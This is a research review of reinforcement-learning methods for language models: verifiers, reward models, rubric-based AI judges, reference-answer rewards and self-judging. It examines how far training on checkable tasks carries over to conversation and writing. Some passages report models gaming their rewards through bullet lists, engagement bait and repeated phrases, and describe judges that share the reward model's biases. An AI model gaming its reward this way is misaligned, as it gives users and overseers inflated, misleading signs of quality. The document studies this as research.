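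The choice of starting model explains more of the difference between the two studies. Huan and colleagues trained a base model, and every RL model in their survey began as one. Hu and colleagues preferred models that had started from ones already able to follow instructions, and their experiment used a model that had already learned to reason. A base model can improve on almost every test by learning to answer clearly, but a model that already does so has only the harder improvements left. The exceptions in Hu and colleagues' survey support this interpretation. The Absolute Zero coding models appear to have started from models without instruction tuning, and two of them had the largest gains in their trained areas.

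Hu and colleagues also repeated their maths experiment with a different small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a statistically significant gain, whereas the original model's had fallen by 1.8. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal for whether training on mathematics helps or harms other subjects. Hu and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter, emphasising that the difference between trained and untrained areas was about five points with both models.

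The choice of tests explains much of the remaining difference between the two studies. Their results on comparable subjects are fairly similar. Both found that RL on mathematics improved programming, and Huan and colleagues' RL model gained only 2.6 points on their one test of medical knowledge, the healthcare examination HeadQA. Its larger gains came from science questions, a planning test and CoQA, which have no close equivalents in the other study. The base model scored 10.7% on the planning test, which is so low for a multiple-choice test that its answers must often have been unusable. The studies also average their results differently, which widens the gap further. Huan and colleagues weight every test equally and count relative gains, so a rise from 10 to 28 counts for far more than one from 68 to 74. Hu and colleagues count percentage points and give more weight to tests with more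 questions.

The findings in *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) are consistent with most of these results. Models trained on mathematics by RL kept a more even range of skills than models trained by SFT, but their absolute gains outside mathematics were limited. RL on checkable problems seems to be a fairly safe way to improve a model at those problems, with real benefits for related subjects and small or uncertain ones for distant subjects. The experiments do not show whether the limit comes from the questions or from how the answers are scored. Yin and colleagues separate these two factors by changing one at a time.

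### A guess at the cost

None of these studies measured how much practice in a checkable subject would replace practice at an uncheckable task, if some skill does carry over. In an online forum discussion, Jacob Pfau guessed that a model would most likely need three to ten times as many training examples if they came from a closely related task instead of the task itself. His example was practising olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer. By his estimate, matching the improvement from 10,000 comparisons of proofs would take 30,000 to 100,000 olympiad problems.

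That would often be worthwhile, because a program can check an answer with almost no effort, while a mathematician must read both proofs. However, Pfau gave no data and pointed out that returns diminish, so the factor would not stay constant within a narrow subject. A multiplier also makes sense only if each extra problem helps at least a little. Where practice has no effect on the other task or makes the model worse at it, more of the same practice cannot make up the difference. Hu and colleagues found that the gap between mathematics and other subjects widened as training on mathematics went on, and then levelled off.

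## Changing the training questions and the reward separately

Comparisons between RLVR and RLHF usually change both the training questions and the reward. If the RLHF model is better at conversation, the reason could be the everyday requests it was trained on, the reward model that scored its replies, or both.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GRLO*, changed the questions and the reward separately. They used three sets of about 5,000 questions. The first contained mathematics problems. The second, Web, contained single-answer questions from many subjects, such as how much work friction does on a heavy mass dragged ten metres. The third, Chat, contained requests with no reference answer, such as a teacher's request for help with a science project. The score came either from a verifier, which compares the final answer with a stored one, or from a reward model, which needs no stored answer.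 Five of the six combinations of question set and reward are possible, because a verifier cannot score the Chat set without stored answers.

Every run used the same optimiser, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), with the same settings. The model makes only one attempt at a question each time, so PPO cannot compare several replies to the same question. Instead, a second network, the critic, predicts the final score from the text so far. With the settings that Yin and colleagues chose, the advantage of token $t$ is

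$$A_t = r(x,y) - V_\psi(x, y_{<t})$$

where $V_\psi$ is the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.6 and the attempt earns 1, the update makes that token more likely. Training consisted of 60 updates with 1,024 attempts each, or about 61,000 attempts, and had no drift penalty.

The main tests of conversation were AlpacaEval 2, with 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard, with 500. In both, an AI judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, compared the model's reply with one from a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval score is a win rate corrected for length. The Arena-Hard score is a win rate in which a decisive win or loss counts three times as much as a narrow one. The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters, include these:

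| Run | Questions | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | none | none | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math-RLVR | Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web-RLVR | Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math-RM | Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat-RM | Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

When the training questions were mathematics, replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. Then replacing the mathematics questions with chat requests, with the same reward model, added another 26.9 and 13.6 points. Web-RM, which combined the Web questions with the reward model, scored 47.8 on AlpacaEval, between the other two models trained with the reward model, and 78.6 on MATH500, about the same as both.

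For this model, most of the gap in conversational performance between RLVR on mathematics and RLHF on chat came from the questions. The reward made more difference on the Web questions (12.7 points on AlpacaEval) than on mathematics, perhaps because answers to the Web questions vary more in ways that a reward model can rank. With mathematics questions, the reward's effect on Arena-Hard could be chance, because scores differed by as much as two points on most tests when Yin and colleagues ran another configuration twice. In practice, a developer can't choose the questions and the reward independently, because the chat requests helped most and only a reward without an answer key can score them.

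### How far practice in mathematics carries

These scores allow a rough answer to how much conversational ability a model can gain from checkable problems alone. One can take the gain from mathematics with a verifier as a share of the gain from chat requests with a reward model:

$$\frac{s_{\text{Math-RLVR}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{Chat-RM}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

On AlpacaEval this is $(29.9 - 4.3)/(61.2 - 4.3)$, or 45%. On Arena-Hard it is $(64.2 - 26.5)/(79.4 - 26.5)$, or 71%.

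Part of the disagreement arises because win rates compress differences near 0% and 100%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts a win rate $w$ into a difference in strength, $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$. On that scale, the shares are about 63% and 68%, but the conversion is approximate because neither test reports a plain win rate. The content of Arena-Hard may also favour the maths-trained model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* attributes one model's weaker result on a newer version of Arena-Hard to that version's high proportion of mathematics and coding.

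The same paper's figures allow a similar calculation for Qwen2.5-7B. Its researchers tested a version that another group had trained on mathematics, and trained the base model themselves on chat requests with a reward model. The maths-trained version achieved 62% of the chat-trained model's gain on AlpacaEval, 80% on WildBench (a set of real users' requests) and 95% on a test of creative writing. Yet the paper presents the maths-trained version as evidence that mathematics does not carry over to chat, comparing it with stronger models that had also learned from another model's answers.

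Shares this large suggest that generalisation from checkable training accounts for much of the gain, but a good part of the gain probably comes from learning to answer at all. On Arena-Hard, 25.6% of the base model's replies were cut off at the limit of 4,096 tokens, compared with 3.2% after Math-RLVR. If all the unfinished replies lost, and the base model could finish them and win as often as it did with the others, its win rate would rise from 26.5% to about 36%. That rise is a quarter of the gain from Math-RLVR. The true contribution may be larger, because decisive losses count three times. Almost any training with a reward would also reduce other faults of base models, such as repeating themselves or continuing with a new question.

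The course of training also fits this explanation. Math-RLVR reached 27.2 on AlpacaEval after five passes through its questions, and ten more passes added only 2.7 points. Chat-RM rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over the same period. The share therefore fell from 60% after five passes to 45% at the end, and it might have kept falling if training had continued.

The clearest evidence comes from four of the runs that Yin and colleagues repeated with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that already follows instructions. Math-RLVR raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3, while Chat-RM raised it to 35.1. On Arena-Hard, the model scored 26.0 before training, 27.2 after Math-RLVR and 45.9 after Chat-RM. Math-RLVR's gain was therefore only 17% of Chat-RM's on AlpacaEval and 6% on Arena-Hard. Math-RM scored 29.9 on AlpacaEval and 31.4 on Arena-Hard, so changing the reward mattered more than it had for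 Qwen3-4B-Base. On AlpacaEval, it mattered slightly more than changing the questions.

The Llama model differs from the Qwen models in family and size as well as in its earlier training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since the shares for Qwen3-8B-Base are about 43% and 59%, not much lower than for the 4-billion-parameter model. Those figures also depend on the training recipe. In the first version of the paper, which used different chat prompts, RLVR on mathematics improved Qwen3-8B-Base's AlpacaEval score by only 24% as much as chat training did. All the models in the study have at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger ones.

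Training on mathematics can therefore teach a base model to answer the message about the dog and end its output after the answer. The results from Llama suggest that this training does little to improve the answers of a model that already replies to such messages.

### What conversation does for mathematics

Transfer in the other direction looks almost complete. Chat-RM scored 79.2 on MATH500 and Math-RLVR scored 79.8, a difference of three problems out of 500. Only 4.4% of the chat requests were about mathematics or statistics, and the reward model had no stored answers. Yin and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by type of error. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of all problems to 20.0% after Chat-RM and 19.6% after Math-RLVR. Better formatting doesn't explain the result, since format errors were below 2% even in the base model.

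Mathematics training has a clearer advantage on harder problems. On three years of the AIME competition, the base model solved 7.7% of problems per attempt, Chat-RM 11.7% and Math-RLVR 14.3%. Chat-RM's gain over the base model was about 60% of Math-RLVR's. On MBPP, a programming test, Chat-RM scored 56.4 and Math-RLVR 61.1.

Training on chat requests probably did not teach the model new mathematics. With 32 attempts at each AIME problem, the base model solved 33.3% of the problems at least once, compared with 36.7% for Chat-RM and 38.9% for Math-RLVR. Both kinds of training raised the success rate on a single attempt by half or more, but they raised the 32-attempt rate much less. They seem mainly to have made the model use what it had learned from text prediction more reliably. This would also explain why training on chat and training on mathematics had nearly the same effect on MATH500.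 The results can therefore be explained without Hu and colleagues' proposal that unstructured reasoning includes the skills of mathematics.

### Mixing and ordering the two

Training on a mixture of mathematics problems and chat requests had no clear advantage on these tests over training on either alone. Yin and colleagues had the reward model score both kinds of question. Over two runs, the trained model averaged 79.6 on MATH500, 53.3 on AlpacaEval and 76.8 on Arena-Hard, which made it about as good as Chat-RM at mathematics and weaker in conversation. Another run combined Web questions, scored by a verifier, with chat requests, scored by the reward model, and ended with 77.6, 43.6 and 72.9 on the same tests.

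AlpacaEval scores rose with the proportion of chat requests. This does not show that training on mathematics harms conversation, because all runs had the same number of updates and each mathematics problem took the place of a chat request. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, training on an equal mixture of mathematics and chat prompts improved both skills.

A developer can also use the two kinds of training one after the other. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, training with the verifier first and the reward model second worked best for mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, uses the opposite order. It starts with a reward model because this makes replies less wordy and repetitive, which leaves more room for reasoning within a fixed length. It then uses verifiers to train instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering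 in turn.

The starting models may explain why the two papers prefer different orders. *Nemotron-Cascade* starts from models trained with SFT to write very long chains of reasoning, so there is a lot to shorten. Qwen3-4B-Base used fewer than 500 tokens on an average MATH500 problem, so there was little to gain from making it more concise.

The first version of Yin and colleagues' paper also tried the order that *Nemotron-Cascade* uses, with RLVR on mathematics after chat training. Adding the mathematics stage raised the average on four harder mathematics tests from 24.9 to 27.7. The whole gain came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, where scores rose from 10.0 to 16.7 and from 3.3 to 10.0, which is two more problems out of 30 on each test. The extra stage did not reliably help or harm conversation. It raised the AlpacaEval score by 5.3 points for Qwen3-4B-Base but lowered it by 1.9 for Qwen3-8B-Base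 and 5.9 for Qwen2.5-3B.

*Nemotron-Cascade* gives two main reasons why a later stage of RL need not erase what the model learned in an earlier one. The model keeps training on text it produces itself, so useful habits continue to appear and earn rewards. The rewards also overlap, since clear and accurate replies score well under almost all of them. Forgetting is more likely when the rewards conflict, for instance if one stage rewards brevity and the next rewards detailed steps on similar questions.

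### What the reward model imitates

The best run in conversation, Chat-RM, was trained with a reward model that imitated people by predicting which replies they would prefer. The run follows neither of Karpathy's routes, because no checker scored its attempts and its training included no example replies.

The preferences were only partly human. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the reward model on 26 million pairs of replies, of which people had fully checked fewer than 500,000. Other reward models and language models selected or labelled the rest, and the language models received similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

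The small human contribution had a large effect. In an early test, adding pairs that people had filtered raised the reward model's average score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for pairs that language models had filtered without human guidance. With repeated rounds of human guidance, an early version of the reward model reached about 83 on this scale, while scores with purely automatic filtering levelled off at 74 to 75.

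The method works less well where people disagree. Liu and colleagues had language models label pairs that people had already labelled. Without human guidance, the models matched the human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With the full method, they matched 93% and 84%. Annotators gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide on. The reward model therefore learned mostly from pairs where one reply was fairly clearly better, and had fewer examples of choices that depend on taste, such as the choice between two good short stories or two kind replies to the friend.

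Training may improve a model very little if the reward model imitates judgement poorly. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* compared reward models by using each to train Llama-3.1-8B after SFT. For models that replied without thinking first, the average score on three chat tests was 7.1 before RL, 8.8 after RL with the weaker ArmoRM, and 33.1 after RL with a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Liu and colleagues used another set of tests and found that the same base model scored 33.2 after SFT, 31.6 after training with an older 8-billion-parameter reward model, and 40.9 after training with their new one.

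The figure of 5,000 chat requests understates the data behind Chat-RM's results, because its reward model had already learned from 26 million comparisons. The verifier used only 5,000 stored answers. Chat-RM's advantage therefore shows the value of those comparisons as well as of practising on chat requests.

### A weak test of copying answers

Yin and colleagues also tested SFT, the plainest form of imitation. Qwen3-4B-Base scored lower on both chat tests after SFT on 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote, than it did before. This is poor evidence for Karpathy's description of imitation as the weaker method, because the scores depend heavily on whose answers the model copies.

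In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, SFT used about 6,000 answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model. The researchers also trained the base models directly by RL on about 7,500 chat prompts, with a reward model and no SFT. These are the scores of the versions that replied without thinking first:

| Model and test | Base | SFT alone | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
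| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 4.5 | 28.8 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 1.7 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, creative writing | 39.1 | 61.9 | 50.7 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, creative writing | 30.2 | 75.2 | 47.5 | 84.2 |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers improved Llama almost as much as RL did on AlpacaEval, and it improved both models' creative writing much more than RL did. A likely reason is that RL can only reinforce attempts the model already makes, while good examples can show it a kind of writing it rarely or never produces. For Llama, SFT followed by RL was better than either alone on both tests.

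SFT on a much larger scale can also give strong results in conversation. NVIDIA's 8- and 14-billion-parameter thinking models in *Nemotron-Cascade* scored 71.7 and 76.9 on Arena-Hard after SFT alone, using millions of answers, most of them written by DeepSeek's models. These scores are not directly comparable with those of Yin and colleagues, who used a different judge and mostly smaller models, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that copying answers is inherently weak.

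As in the SFT experiments on mathematics, the models mainly copied other language models rather than people. The developers of those models had probably already used RL and human preferences to improve the answers, so SFT passed on some of the benefit of imitating judgements.

### Judges and reward models with similar preferences

AI judges produced all of these conversation scores, and they may share the reward model's preferences. If both give higher scores to confident introductions or neat lists, RL can raise the score by adding them, whether or not people find the replies better. This is a particular concern because the models that labelled pairs for Liu and colleagues included Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the successor to the judge that Yin and colleagues used.

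*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that AI judges favoured models trained on data produced by the judge or a related model, and that this bias was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. The connection is less direct here, because related models supplied preferences rather than answers to copy. But both chat tests include many subjective requests, and the bias would favour the runs that used the reward model over those that used a verifier.

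Yin and colleagues responded partly by using a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the same instructions and reference replies. A judge from another family is a useful check because *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the bias towards long replies varies between model families. But it is not fully independent, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also labelled pairs for the reward model, and judges from different companies may have learned similar preferences from similar data. Agreement between the two judges would be stronger evidence against a preference peculiar to Qwen's models than against one shared by most language models.

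Yin and colleagues also replied by controlling for style. Chat-RM's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the verifier runs. Correcting for length lowered its win rate from 68.8% to 61.2%, still about twice that of Math-RLVR. On Arena-Hard, adjusting for length and formatting such as headings and lists lowered the scores of the runs with chat requests by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change the order of the runs.

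Corrections for length and formatting miss subtler habits such as engagement bait, meaning phrases intended to keep the reader interested. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, models trained to reply directly exploited the reward with surface features such as bullet lists, while those trained to think first used less obvious methods, including engagement bait. A reply to the friend could end with a touching question because the reward model scores such endings highly, and an AI judge might do the same.

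There is some evidence that people would agree with the judges. The reward model matched human choices in 81.2% of the comparisons that Liu and colleagues had kept out of training, while OpenAI's GPT-4o matched them in 74.3%. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, human evaluators preferred an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a reward model to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model that had not had this training. So training with a reward model can produce improvements that people notice, although this evaluation did not compare a reward model with a verifier.

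Shared preferences are therefore unlikely to explain the whole advantage of Chat-RM, but they may exaggerate it. If so, Math-RLVR achieved a larger share of Chat-RM's improvement in conversation than the measured 45% or 71%. Blind comparisons by people of replies from the two models would test this better than another AI judge.

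## Rubrics and AI judges in place of a checker

The reward model behind Chat-RM was trained on millions of comparisons, and its scores come without reasons. Other methods need fewer comparisons and make the basis for each score explicit. Developers write down what a good answer to a particular question should contain, or choose one good answer as a reference, and a program or an AI judge compares each attempt with that description or reference. For emotional support and fiction, researchers have also tried simulated users and networks trained to distinguish human writing from machine writing.

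### Scoring a medical answer by hand

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave every training question its own rubric. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and an AI judge decides whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

If the only criterion is that the final answer matches a stored one, this is the reward of RLVR.

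One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the excess acid, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). It then recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

Suppose that attempt A works through the calculation, cites the patient's weight and blood values, and recommends all 780 mEq. Attempt B recommends about 150 mEq and warns against going faster, but shows no calculation. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the two attempts score as follows:

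| Criterion | Category | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the arithmetic | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
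| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total, out of 5.3 | | | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Attempt A earns $2.4/5.3 = 0.45$ and attempt B earns $2.6/5.3 = 0.49$. The rewards are almost the same, although A recommends five times the safe dose. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but a weighted sum does not enforce that. The rewards also depend on how strictly the judge reads each criterion. The full text of the arithmetic criterion also mentions the reduced dose, so a strict judge would not give A that credit, and its reward would fall to 0.32.

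Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one mark from 1 to 10, which lets the judge treat the overdose as ruining the answer. This version did best overall, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

### Who writes the criteria

OpenAI's GPT-4o, rather than a doctor, wrote this rubric and the other medical ones, and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. Both used the question and a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions in each field, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Many of the questions are close to verifiable. For example, a program could look for "150 mEq" in the answer above. In such cases, a rubric adds credit for the explanation.

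The models that write rubrics can also repeat mistakes in the questions. One chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The rubric lists explaining how immulcifiers work as an important criterion. A model could lose marks for pointing out that the word doesn't exist.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 16 attempts at each question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method achieved relative gains over RL on a judge's direct mark from 1 to 10. These were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

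A further experiment separates the possible causes. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| RL, judge gives a direct mark | 23.9 |
| RL, judge compares with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| RL, rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0 |
| RL, rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
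| RL, rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9 |

The best rubric method scored 12 points more than direct marking. Nearly eight of those points came from showing the judge a good answer, and turning that answer into a rubric added the other four. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed comparison with a reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. What appears to be the same method scored 35.9 in one of their comparisons and 37.2 in another, so differences of about a point mean little. The weights seem to matter less than the range of criteria. Removing the category labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9.

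The first row is relevant to Karpathy's view of imitation. Expert answers helped much more as a standard for judging the model's own attempts than as text to copy. This is one of the few direct comparisons between imitating outputs and using similar material for judgement. The test may exaggerate the difference, because its criteria reward completeness and a doctor's answer may be brief. The test also favours the rubric methods, which trained the model on the same kind of marking.

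GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards and also graded the main tests, so a model that learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would also have scored well on those tests. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so the gain there is a useful check, but it was much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues also tested whether rubrics help judges recognise good medical answers. They took about 3,000 answers that clinicians had approved and had o3 make each one worse, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges of every size picked the original more often when they had a rubric, and small judges benefited most. Rubrics written from reference answers probably had an unfair advantage, since the reference was presumably the answer the judge was meant to prefer. Rubrics written without a reference also helped, though less.

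### Rewards from a reference answer without a judge

Since so much of the benefit came from the reference answer, one might try to do without the judge. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, reward a model for thinking that makes the reference answer more probable. Their method, JEPO, treats the thinking $c$ as a hidden step between the question $x$ and the reference $a^*$. The aim is to increase the probability of the reference averaged over all the thinking the model might do, which is impractical to optimise directly. JEPO therefore increases a lower bound:

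$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)\big]$$

Jensen's inequality holds here because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If a reference has probability 0.2 after one line of thought and 0.05 after another, the average of the logarithms is −2.30 and the logarithm of the average is −2.08. Tang and colleagues found that training went better when they averaged the probabilities over several attempts before taking the logarithm, which gives a tighter bound.

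Each update has two parts. The first is RL on the thinking, with the log-probability of the reference as the reward. The second is SFT on the reference, given the thinking the model has just produced. The method therefore combines practice with imitation and uses no checker or judge.

On the MATH test problems, JEPO did about as well as RL with a checker. Tang and colleagues then used about 22,000 maths questions, at least 40% of which had answers their checking program couldn't handle, such as a whole inequality. When an AI judge helped to mark the answers, JEPO ended slightly ahead of RL with the checker, especially on the questions the program couldn't check. RL with the checker also improved performance on those questions. This is a small generalisation from checkable to uncheckable questions, since both kinds were mathematics and differed mainly in the form of the answer.

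On proofs, which have no short final answer, models trained with JEPO gave the reference proofs in the test set a higher probability than models trained with SFT did, at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues did not grade any proofs that the models wrote, because they considered even leading models unreliable at assessing proofs. A higher probability for the reference proofs does not necessarily mean that a model writes better ones, and in their experiment with mixed questions, RL with a checker raised accuracy without making the reference answers more probable.

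Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, instead check whether an attempt contains the same key words as a reference. A language model lists the main points of the reference and picks out a few short keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. During training, a program finds these keywords in the attempt and measures the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both texts. If $K_z^m$ and $K_y^m$ are the keywords for point $m$ in the reference and in the attempt, the content reward over $M$ points is

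$$r_c = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest common sequence of } K_z^m \text{ and } K_y^m}{\max(|K_z^m|, |K_y^m|)}$$

Suppose a reference reply to the friend whose dog died has the keywords "sorry", "miss her" and "door". An attempt containing "sorry" followed by "door" would get two thirds of the credit for that point. The other half of the reward comes from small programs, also written by a language model, that check style, such as length and formatting.

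These are the average scores on five tests of conversation and instruction following, for two sizes of Qwen2.5 base model:

| Training | Examples | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| SFT | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| RL, reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RL, AI judge with rubrics | 10,000 | 28.3 | 37.2 |
| RL, reward chain | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

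Surprisingly, counting keywords did better than one of the reward models by Liu and colleagues, and rubrics had no advantage over that reward model on everyday requests. Jiang and colleagues claim that the reward chain substantially outperforms SFT on ten times as much data, but its lead is only 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.3 for the larger. The larger model's widest lead was on IFEval, where a program checks whether the model followed instructions, much as the style programs do in training. The reward chain has a clearer advantage in helping the model retain what it already knew. SFT on 100,000 examples lowered the smaller model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66.8 to 60.4, while the reward chain raised it to 67.9. This fits the earlier evidence that models lose less when they learn from their own attempts.

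GPT-4o-mini wrote all the reference answers, so a model trained with this method learns from another language model's behaviour rather than people's. The method also depends on good answers sharing words. A kind reply that asked what the dog was like might share almost no keywords with the reference, while a list of the right words in the right order would get full marks for content.

### Where the judge's competence comes from

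In most of these methods, the judge has something the model in training lacks, which lets it grade work the model cannot yet do. For Gunjal and colleagues, this was a reference answer and help from stronger models. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* uses rubrics derived from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, which the judge has access to but the model in training never sees. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained in this way also improved on four tests of mathematics and science whose questions did not come from those documents. So some skill seems to carry over from judged answers to checkable ones, as it did when Yin and colleagues trained on chat requests.

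No document contains the answer for a letter of condolence or a short story. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tried instead to use checkable tasks to make the judge competent. According to Kimi's website, the company's 2025 model Kimi K2 acts as its own critic and grades work such as research reports against rubrics, while the company uses the model's attempts at checkable tasks to keep the critic up to date.

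The critic first learns from examples of human preferences during SFT. In RL, K2 writes several replies to a request, and the critic compares them in pairs using three kinds of rubric. Some state the assistant's general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. The critic is allowed to weigh most of these criteria against its own judgement.

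If the critic favours a mathematical solution that a checker finds to be wrong, training can make that mistake less likely. Nothing corrects the critic in the same way when it ranks two replies to the friend. Moonshot expects what the critic learns from mathematics to improve its judgement of those replies too. This is a bet that skill at judging generalises, whereas Amodei's bet is on skill at producing answers.

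Some parts of judgement could plausibly transfer from tasks that can be checked to tasks that cannot. A critic that learns to notice an unsupported step in a proof may also notice an unsupported claim in a research report. It is harder to see how training on mathematics could teach it which of two true and well-meant sentences would comfort someone. Moonshot credits its method with improvements in creative writing, understanding what users want and complex reasoning, but these claims are about the whole system. Its description of the method does not compare the critic with one that learned only from preferences, which is the experiment that would test whether judgement transfers. K2 therefore shows that a large developer considered the method worth using, but is little evidence of transfer.

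### The gap between judging and producing

A judge may also need no outside help, if a model can recognise better work than it usually produces. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, define this gap precisely. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the quality of a response. A model's ability to produce is the average quality of a single attempt. Its ability to judge is the average quality of the attempt $y_{i^*}$ that it picks as the best of $N$. The gap is the difference:

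$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, y_{i^*})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x, y)\big]$$

The experiment used short stories. A Qwen3 model wrote $N$ stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and chose the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then compared the chosen story with others by the same Qwen3 model. The chosen stories won more than half the time even when $N$ was 2, and won more often as $N$ grew. The effect was larger for the model with 8 billion parameters than for the one with 4 billion.

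A model could meet this definition and still be a poor critic. With two stories, a model that agreed with GPT-5.2 only 55% of the time would show a gap. The result means that the model's judgement contains some useful information, at least by GPT-5.2's standards. RL can use even a weak signal, because it averages over many comparisons.

Motwani and colleagues then trained the 4-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. For each prompt, the model wrote eight stories, and the judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot was coherent. A story's reward for that criterion was the share of the other stories it beat, so one that beat five of the other seven earned 5/7. Training started with one criterion and added another every 100 updates. The newest criterion had half the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the rest equally. With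 four criteria, the weights were $\tfrac{1}{6}, \tfrac{1}{6}, \tfrac{1}{6}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons between stories from the trained model and the starting model. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the comparisons, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. This is better evidence than there is for most of the methods above, because people judged the results and this stage of training used no human ratings.

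The trained model also did better against larger models on FictionBench, a test in which GPT-5.2 compares stories. Its win rate rose from 12.1% to 40.0% against the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 1.8% to 27.9% against the 14-billion-parameter model. It still lost most of the time, so judging its own work only partly compensated for its smaller size. Larger models benefited more from the training, as one would expect if they are better judges. After training, a 0.6-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 54.6% of the time, and a 14-billion-parameter model did so 75.2% of the time.

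Motwani and colleagues emphasise that the method needs no new data, human annotation or stronger teacher, but that is true only of this stage of training. Someone has to write the rubric, and the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, probably with the help of human preferences. Before that, it was trained on a great deal of human writing, including criticism and reviews. Some of its ability to judge a story therefore probably comes from imitating human judgement in earlier training.

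### Training hard against an imperfect judge

A judge that is right about most ordinary answers may be wrong about the unusual ones that RL finds and reinforces, so its scores can become less reliable as training continues.

When Motwani and colleagues trained models on a fixed rubric, the training reward rose steadily almost to its maximum, but the win rate on FictionBench reached about 55–65% early on and then stopped improving. Some stories from these models contained more repeated phrases, and a few had stray words from other languages.

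They also trained models on a single criterion each, such as character development, for 200 updates. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 updates and then declined. The characters may really have improved, as the judge's scores indicated, while the story got worse in ways the criterion did not cover. If so, a better judge would not solve the problem, but a broader set of criteria might.

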